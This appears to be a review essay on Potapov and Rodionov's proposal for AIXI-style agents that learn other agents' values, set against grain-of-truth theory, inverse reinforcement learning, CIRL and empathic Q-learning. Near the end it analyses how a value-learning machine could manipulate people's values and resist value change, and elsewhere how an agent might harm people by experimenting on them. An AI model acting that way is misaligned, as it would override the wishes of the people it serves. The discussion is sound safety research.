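Potapov and Rodionov mention that AIXI has theoretical difficulties with worlds that contain other AIXI agents, but they set these aside. AIXI considers only environments that a program can compute. No program can compute AIXI, so AIXI doesn't consider worlds that contain a second AIXI. Potapov and Rodionov's simplifying assumption that other agents have AIXI's form therefore requires programs $\tilde p^{(i)}$ that can't exist.

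Game theorists call the general difficulty the grain of truth problem. The task is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best strategy for a player who is unsure which of its strategies the opponents are using.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, solved the problem with a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that programs can query to learn whether a given program will output 1 with more than a given probability. A program could even query the oracle about itself, to learn whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the other digit, which would make any definite answer wrong. The oracle avoids this by answering at random, so that the program outputs each digit half the time. Agents that can query such an oracle can reason about others as powerful as themselves. No computer can run the oracle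 exactly, but a program can approach its answers over time. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, later completed the proof for the original game-theory version of the problem.

Neither solution needs a world model that represents other agents separately. Leike and colleagues treat all other agents as part of each agent's "subjective environment", and Wyeth and colleagues note that an agent's beliefs needn't separate an opponent from the rest of the world. So a universal agent doesn't need an ethical bias to learn to predict other agents. Representing them separately is more useful for adopting their values, because the agent can't adopt a value that its model doesn't identify.

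Leike and colleagues also describe a case that shows the difficulty of inferring values from behaviour. Two agents repeatedly show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. The agent that wants a mismatch shows heads every time and loses two rounds out of three. It started out almost certain that any departure from its routine would mean zero reward forever, so it never tries tails and never collects the evidence that would correct this belief. An observer who ignored the agent's beliefs would conclude that it prefers to lose.

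Agents can also cooperate without adopting each other's values. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes universal agents that predict their own actions as well as the world's responses. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself in this game because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

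Meulemans and colleagues show that this kind of reasoning follows from the preference for short programs, because a world whose agents share code takes fewer bits to describe. This gives some support to using oneself as a template for others. But each of their agents still maximises its own reward, and the theory requires all of them to consult the same oracle. A person and a newly built AI wouldn't share an oracle and might have little in common.

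### The empathic policy

Potapov and Rodionov tested the adoption of values in another two-agent world. The empathic agent's target is the sum of its own reward and the other agent's, but it never receives the other agent's reward. It has to estimate what the other agent likes, and it does this by experiment:

1. Whenever it is in a certain state, it takes the same action, and it keeps this up for some time.
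2. It counts how often that state comes up.
3. It repeats this with its other actions and compares the counts.

If the state comes up more often with one action than with another, the other agent is presumably trying to reach it. The empathic agent uses the relative frequencies as its estimate of the other agent's values and adds them to its own reward, much as the earlier agent added its stored values.

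Suppose a household robot makes coffee whenever someone comes into the kitchen, and people come in 30 times in 1,000 cycles. It then plays the trumpet instead, and they come in 10 times. The robot gives coffee a value of 0.75 and the trumpet 0.25.

The paper reports its results as bar charts of average reward. The other agent earned least when the first agent cared only about its own reward. It earned almost as much when the first agent used these estimates as when the first agent saw the other agent's rewards directly. The first agent's own reward fell when it was empathic, which Potapov and Rodionov find perfectly acceptable. They still include that reward in the sum because it may carry useful information about survival. They say the method works even when the other agent's actions and states are hidden. The actions can be hidden, but the first agent can count visits only because it sees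 the state of the world that the two agents share.

The policy resembles the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed nine years later, in that the empathic agent changes how the world responds and watches whether anyone adapts. This might also help it detect settled agents, since a change in its behaviour gives them something new to learn.

Visit frequency can be a poor guide to value, though. The other agent may stay in a state because it can't leave. If the robot locked someone in the kitchen, it would find that person there in every cycle and infer that they valued being locked in. People also spend a lot of time in places they don't value for their own sake, such as corridors and traffic jams, and hardly any time at fire exits, which they do value.

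Frequencies also can't show how bad an action is, because they can't fall below zero. In the stored-value experiment, a reward of -100 marked the bad action. With frequencies, an action people avoid because it is dull and one they avoid because it is deadly would both score close to 0, and a modest reward of the agent's own could outweigh either score. Potapov and Rodionov say that the estimates should in general be normalised, but this wouldn't separate two actions with the same score.

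The empathic agent also has to experiment on the agent it is meant to help. To learn that people hate an action, it has to repeat the action long enough for them to learn to stay away. In the simulation, the other agent loses some reward, but people could be injured repeatedly. The empathic agent would have to test every action in every state. With 50 states and four actions, this would take 200,000 cycles if it tested each combination separately for 1,000 cycles. People's tastes and habits could change in the meantime, and anyone who worked out what the agent was counting could visit a state more often just to influence the result.

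## Does the proposal answer the main problems of value learning?

Counting visits works only if people tend to go where they want to be. An observer can't check this by watching, because behaviour depends both on what people want and on how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that no amount of observation can separate the two. Their result applies to all inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour.

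### Behaviour doesn't fix values

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the person's reward function and $p$ is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the person if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the person's actual policy, or what they do in every situation.

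Consider a man who sets his alarm for six every evening, then turns it off every morning and sleeps until eight. At least four pairs fit him:

| What he wants | How he chooses | How a machine could help |
|---|---|---|
| To set the alarm and sleep in ($R$) | Takes the action with the highest reward | Let him sleep |
| The exact opposite ($-R$) | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Stop him doing either |
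| Nothing (every reward is 0) | Follows his routine regardless of reward | No way to help |
| To get up at six | Plans well in the evening, gives in to comfort in the morning | Wake him |

Most people would pick the last one. Watching the man in other situations wouldn't confirm that choice, because $R$ can give a reward of 1 to whatever he does in any situation.

A universal agent's preference for short programs doesn't help either. Any pair that fits the man has to generate his behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The first three pairs come close to this minimum, since each adds only a line or two to the description. The fourth also has to specify which of his actions are mistakes and how strong his weakness is. If the first pair takes 1,020 bits and the fourth takes 1,100, the fourth gets only $2^{-80}$ times as much weight as the first.

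Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the first three kinds of pair are always among the shortest, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer, and they support this by pointing out how much detail an account of human bias needs, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But even if the conjecture is false, reversing the signs in the sensible pair gives an equally good fit at almost the same length.

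The same sign reversal works on Potapov and Rodionov's detection test. If the learner reverses the sign of every reward and initial estimate in the two-agent model and has SARSA choose the action with the lowest estimate, the model produces exactly the same history. A learner that adopted the reversed values would work against the other agent at every step.

Potapov and Rodionov avoid the problem by assuming, as a first step, that other agents are universal reasoners with perfect values. This assumption rules out people who choose the worst action or have no preferences, but it still allows the first row of the table, so the machine would treat every human mistake as something the person wanted.

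Potapov and Rodionov's best reply is probably the ethical bias. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result depends on the programming language, and that in some languages the sensible pair would be the shortest. The ethical bias is already a change to the language, and designers could extend it with knowledge of how people typically go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call such knowledge "normative assumptions" and argue that people must share some, because people often agree about what someone else wants. Potapov and Rodionov's design has a place for these assumptions, but they don't say what those should be.

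Looking inside an agent can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money or want to flatter him by letting him win. If her decision procedure calculates the odds from the cards, she wants the money. If she instead infers from Bob's confidence that he has the better hand, and calls for that reason, she wants him to win. But the observer has to know what the parts of the procedure represent, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a short program.

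### How accurate must a model of people be?

No model of human error will be exactly right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred values, and derive exact conditions under which the standard models are robust to such errors. They also cite experiments in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred rewards and better models led to smaller errors.

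Later results are mixed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the objective, and proves that the learned reward carries over to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own. If the learner is wrong only about how randomly the demonstrator acts, the learned reward changes only in scale. This is reassuring about small errors, but the man with the alarm makes the same mistake every morning. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) says that inference from a wrong model of behaviour can be "highly brittle". It proposes that the learner first learn how behaviour relates to reward by studying people doing tasks whose rewards it already knows. Potapov and Rodionov's teachers could provide such tasks while they are still sending social rewards.

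Other work tries to describe human error more closely. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that modelling people's systematic errors improves estimates of their rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods of this kind assume that a person's policy never changes, which isn't true of anyone who is still learning.

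Some errors can't be detected from behaviour alone. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study people who choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. If two slot machines pay out 80% and 50% of the time, a player who fails to notice half of her wins will think they pay out 40% and 25% of the time. She will therefore behave exactly like an attentive player at machines that really pay out at those rates. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can't do better than guess which player it is watching.

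They also study confirmation bias, in which a player discounts losses on a machine she already believes in. Such a player may stay at the worse machine forever, and a learner that counted visits would infer that she preferred it. An observer can expose this bias by making the machine fail many times in a row, because only a biased player will carry on. The test can't identify a player who overlooks wins, since she notices losses as well as anyone.

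These results support Potapov and Rodionov's decision to have the agent experiment as well as watch. They also show that an experiment has to target a particular kind of error, but the visit-counting experiment is based on the assumption that there are no errors.

### Situations that nobody has faced

A complete account of the preferences people have shown would still leave out others they hold. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of a scorpion in the bedroom. Few people want one there, but most have never had a chance to show it. The more a machine can do, the more such cases it has to judge, including catastrophes that have never happened.

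The solution, according to de Font-Reaulx, is that people hold most of their values for the sake of other values. Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. In general, the value of an outcome $o$ is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here $r(o)$ is how much she values $o$ for its own sake, and $\mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$ is the difference she believes $o$ makes to the expected value of another outcome $x_i$. If having flu is worth -100 to Miriam, and she thinks vaccination reduces her risk from 20% to 5%, the vaccination is worth $0.15 \times 100 = 15$. If flu died out, the vaccination would be worth nothing.

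A machine that understands this can infer from Miriam's vaccination that she dislikes flu, and then reason about treatments that don't exist yet. De Font-Reaulx argues that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would tend to conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding, and would have no way to make these further inferences.

Potapov and Rodionov's generalized states give a new situation the value of the kind of situation it resembles. This may be enough for another broken cup, but a live scorpion looks much like a plastic one, and the important difference is what happens when someone steps on it. Vaccination would also keep its stored value of 15 after flu had died out, just as the corridor that once led to food keeps its value.

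Potapov and Rodionov's multi-agent model could do better than this. If the program for another agent has AIXI's form, it predicts consequences and adds up rewards, so it represents the agent's beliefs separately from its wants. A learner that recovered such a program for Miriam could run it on a situation she had never faced. Their experiments don't use this ability. The empathic agent in them fills in a table with one number for each action in each state, and the table has no entry for a new state.

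De Font-Reaulx's method also depends on getting the first inference right. If Miriam was vaccinated only because her employer required it, the machine will be wrong about flu and about everything it derives from that. De Font-Reaulx points out that we can confidently predict that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger, wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. But we have similar bodies to the cousin's and, if Armstrong and Mindermann are right, similar normative assumptions, while a new machine would have neither.

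Values can also rest on false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a machine should help someone smoke if they smoke only because they think it is harmless, and leaves the question open. An agent that copied values from behaviour would help. An agent with a full model of the smoker could at least tell that the belief was false, but it would still need a rule for how to respond.

### Whose values count?

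Potapov and Rodionov add the other agent's reward to the learner's own when there is only one other agent. Adding the rewards of several agents requires a common unit. Multiplying all of one person's rewards by ten doesn't change how that person behaves, but it gives them ten times as much influence on the total. Relative visit frequencies put everyone on the same scale, but then a whim can count as much as a desperate need.

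The learner also needs a rule for combining the numbers. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, mention taking either the average or the minimum across agents. Suppose one plan gives three people 9, 9 and 0, and another gives each of them 5. The first plan has the higher average, 6 to 5, but the second has the higher minimum, 5 to 0. Observing the three people more closely won't show which rule is right.

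Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat people as sharing a list of values but weighting them differently. Their method learns what each value means in a given setting and how much weight each person gives it. They describe combining the results as a separate step. The method starts from a ready-made list of relevant values, which Potapov and Rodionov's agent wouldn't have.

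Universal empathy also sets no limit on whose values count. Someone could write a million simple programs that all pursued the same goal and use them to outweigh the values of a city's residents. Potapov and Rodionov could restrict empathy to "mature" agents, but the learner would then need to recognise good values before it had learned any.

Potapov and Rodionov take this to its limit when they ask whether the Universe is an agent. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction shows that the Universe can always be described as an agent that wants to do exactly what it does. This description is no shorter than the laws of physics, so a learner that preferred short models would have little reason to choose it. It would also be harmless, because anything the learner did would satisfy the Universe's wish. A goal that can be achieved to different degrees would be more worrying. For example, if the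 learner decided that the Universe wanted to spread heat as evenly as possible, it could burn things to advance that goal.

A machine that adopts people's values may also have a reason to change those values. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine that is almost sure that only a person's present wishes matter, but thinks there is a small chance that any new wishes it gives them would matter just as much. Suppose that chance is 1%, and the best the machine can do for the present wishes is worth 50. It could instead give the person a wish that it can satisfy completely, worth 100, while serving the old wishes almost as well, at 49.8. Changing the person is then worth $0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 49.8 = 50.3$, which is more than 50, so the machine does it. If the person isn't fully rational, the machine has a reason to interfere even if it is certain that only the present wishes matter,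 because it could make the person better at getting what they already want.

Potapov and Rodionov don't discuss the risk that their agent would manipulate people's values. It learns values from behaviour, so it would treat a manipulated person as someone with new values. The agent could instead judge each plan by the values people hold beforehand, as in Hibbard's proposal, and relearn those values from time to time. But if it protected its current goals, it would then have a reason to stop people from changing their values.

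### A learner that stays uncertain

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is uncertain about human values and a human who has a reason to teach it. They play a game in which both receive the human's reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates it as the human acts.

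In their example, the human values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 to the human, and one of each is worth 1. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, and the robot would respond with 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.02 on the first two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

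Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human steering a robot around a grid. A human who only maximised reward went to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A human who was trying to teach visited the other good areas too. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching demonstration than after the reward-maximising one. A learner that only counted visits would misinterpret the teaching demonstration, because it would not take into account that the human was trying to teach.

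"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" warns against a robot that takes human rewards as its own, since a robot that watched people in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself. Potapov and Rodionov invite this objection when they write of adopting values, but their formula avoids it because the learner's target includes the reward that the other agent gets. The learner would therefore want the other agent to have the coffee.

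A bigger difference is in how the proposal handles uncertainty. Potapov and Rodionov's framework can represent uncertainty about values, because AIXI weighs many models at once and different models can give the same person different values. But their empathic agent reduces its evidence to a single number for each action and doesn't record how reliable that number is, so it can't tell when it would be worth asking people what they value.

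Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human knows $\theta$ and that $\theta$ never changes, and it leaves groups of people with competing aims to future work. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made larger problems solvable and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. The robot still needs some model of how human actions depend on $\theta$, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too.

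### Learners that start from themselves

Bussmann and colleagues' learner assumes that other agents like what it likes. It uses deep Q-learning, which estimates long-run rewards with a neural network instead of a table. To judge a situation, it estimates how good the situation would be for itself if it were in the other agent's place, then takes a weighted average of that estimate and its own value. The weight on its own value, called selfishness, ranges from 1, which makes it an ordinary learner, to 0, which makes it consider only the other agent.

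In one experiment, a robot shares a small grid with a cat that wanders at random. The robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it keeps working. When the two collide, their positions determine which one gets hurt. A hurt cat is removed from the grid, and the cat is the only danger to the robot, so a selfish robot does well by hurting it. Less selfish robots learned more slowly, but they eventually learned to survive without hurting the cat.

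In the other experiment, a robot and a human collect nine batteries. The first battery is worth 1 to whoever picks it up, and each further one is worth 0.1 less. The rewards were most equal when the robot gave itself and the human the same weight. At a selfishness of 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

A robot that has been hurt can use this method to estimate how bad an injury would be for a cat without injuring any cats, which it couldn't do from visit counts. But the method goes wrong where the robot's needs differ from the cat's. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that gets a reward for plugging itself into a wall. They also built the swap by hand, using information about the cat that the robot couldn't see.

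Senadeera, George and colleagues (2023), in *EMOTE*, try to allow for different tastes. If the learner collects green pellets and another agent collects red ones, for example, a neural network learns to redraw the scene with the colours swapped, and the learner values the redrawn scene as if it were its own. The network learns this by matching the other agent's actions while changing the scene as little as possible. The method works only if the two agents' goals are similar enough for such a swap to exist. It also treats the other agent's actions as the ones the learner would choose in that agent's place, so it would still interpret a person's mistakes as preferences.

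In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Robyn Wyrick (2025) looks for empathy inside a network instead of building it into the value function. Mirror neurons are brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another animal do the same thing. Wyrick trained small networks on a cooperative game called Frog and Toad and found units that responded similarly to the network's own distress and its partner's. These patterns appeared when the network was about the right size for the task, since a network with too much capacity can memorise each case. Some of the units fed into circuits for helping. But a shared representation of distress doesn't guarantee concern, and Wyrick notes that people who feel another's pain sometimes act only to relieve their own discomfort.

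### Reception

Müller's editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, describes Potapov and Rodionov's proposal in one sentence as an approach that learns values from more "mature" systems instead of relying on rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann, Bussmann and colleagues, and Wyrick don't cite the paper, so their work's similarities to the proposal aren't evidence of influence.

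Bussmann and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no earlier reinforcement learning design based on the golden rule, "treat others as you would like to be treated". They suggested, as a later step, the "platinum rule" of treating others as those others would like to be treated, perhaps by inferring their rewards from behaviour. Potapov and Rodionov had tried a simple version of this in 2013.
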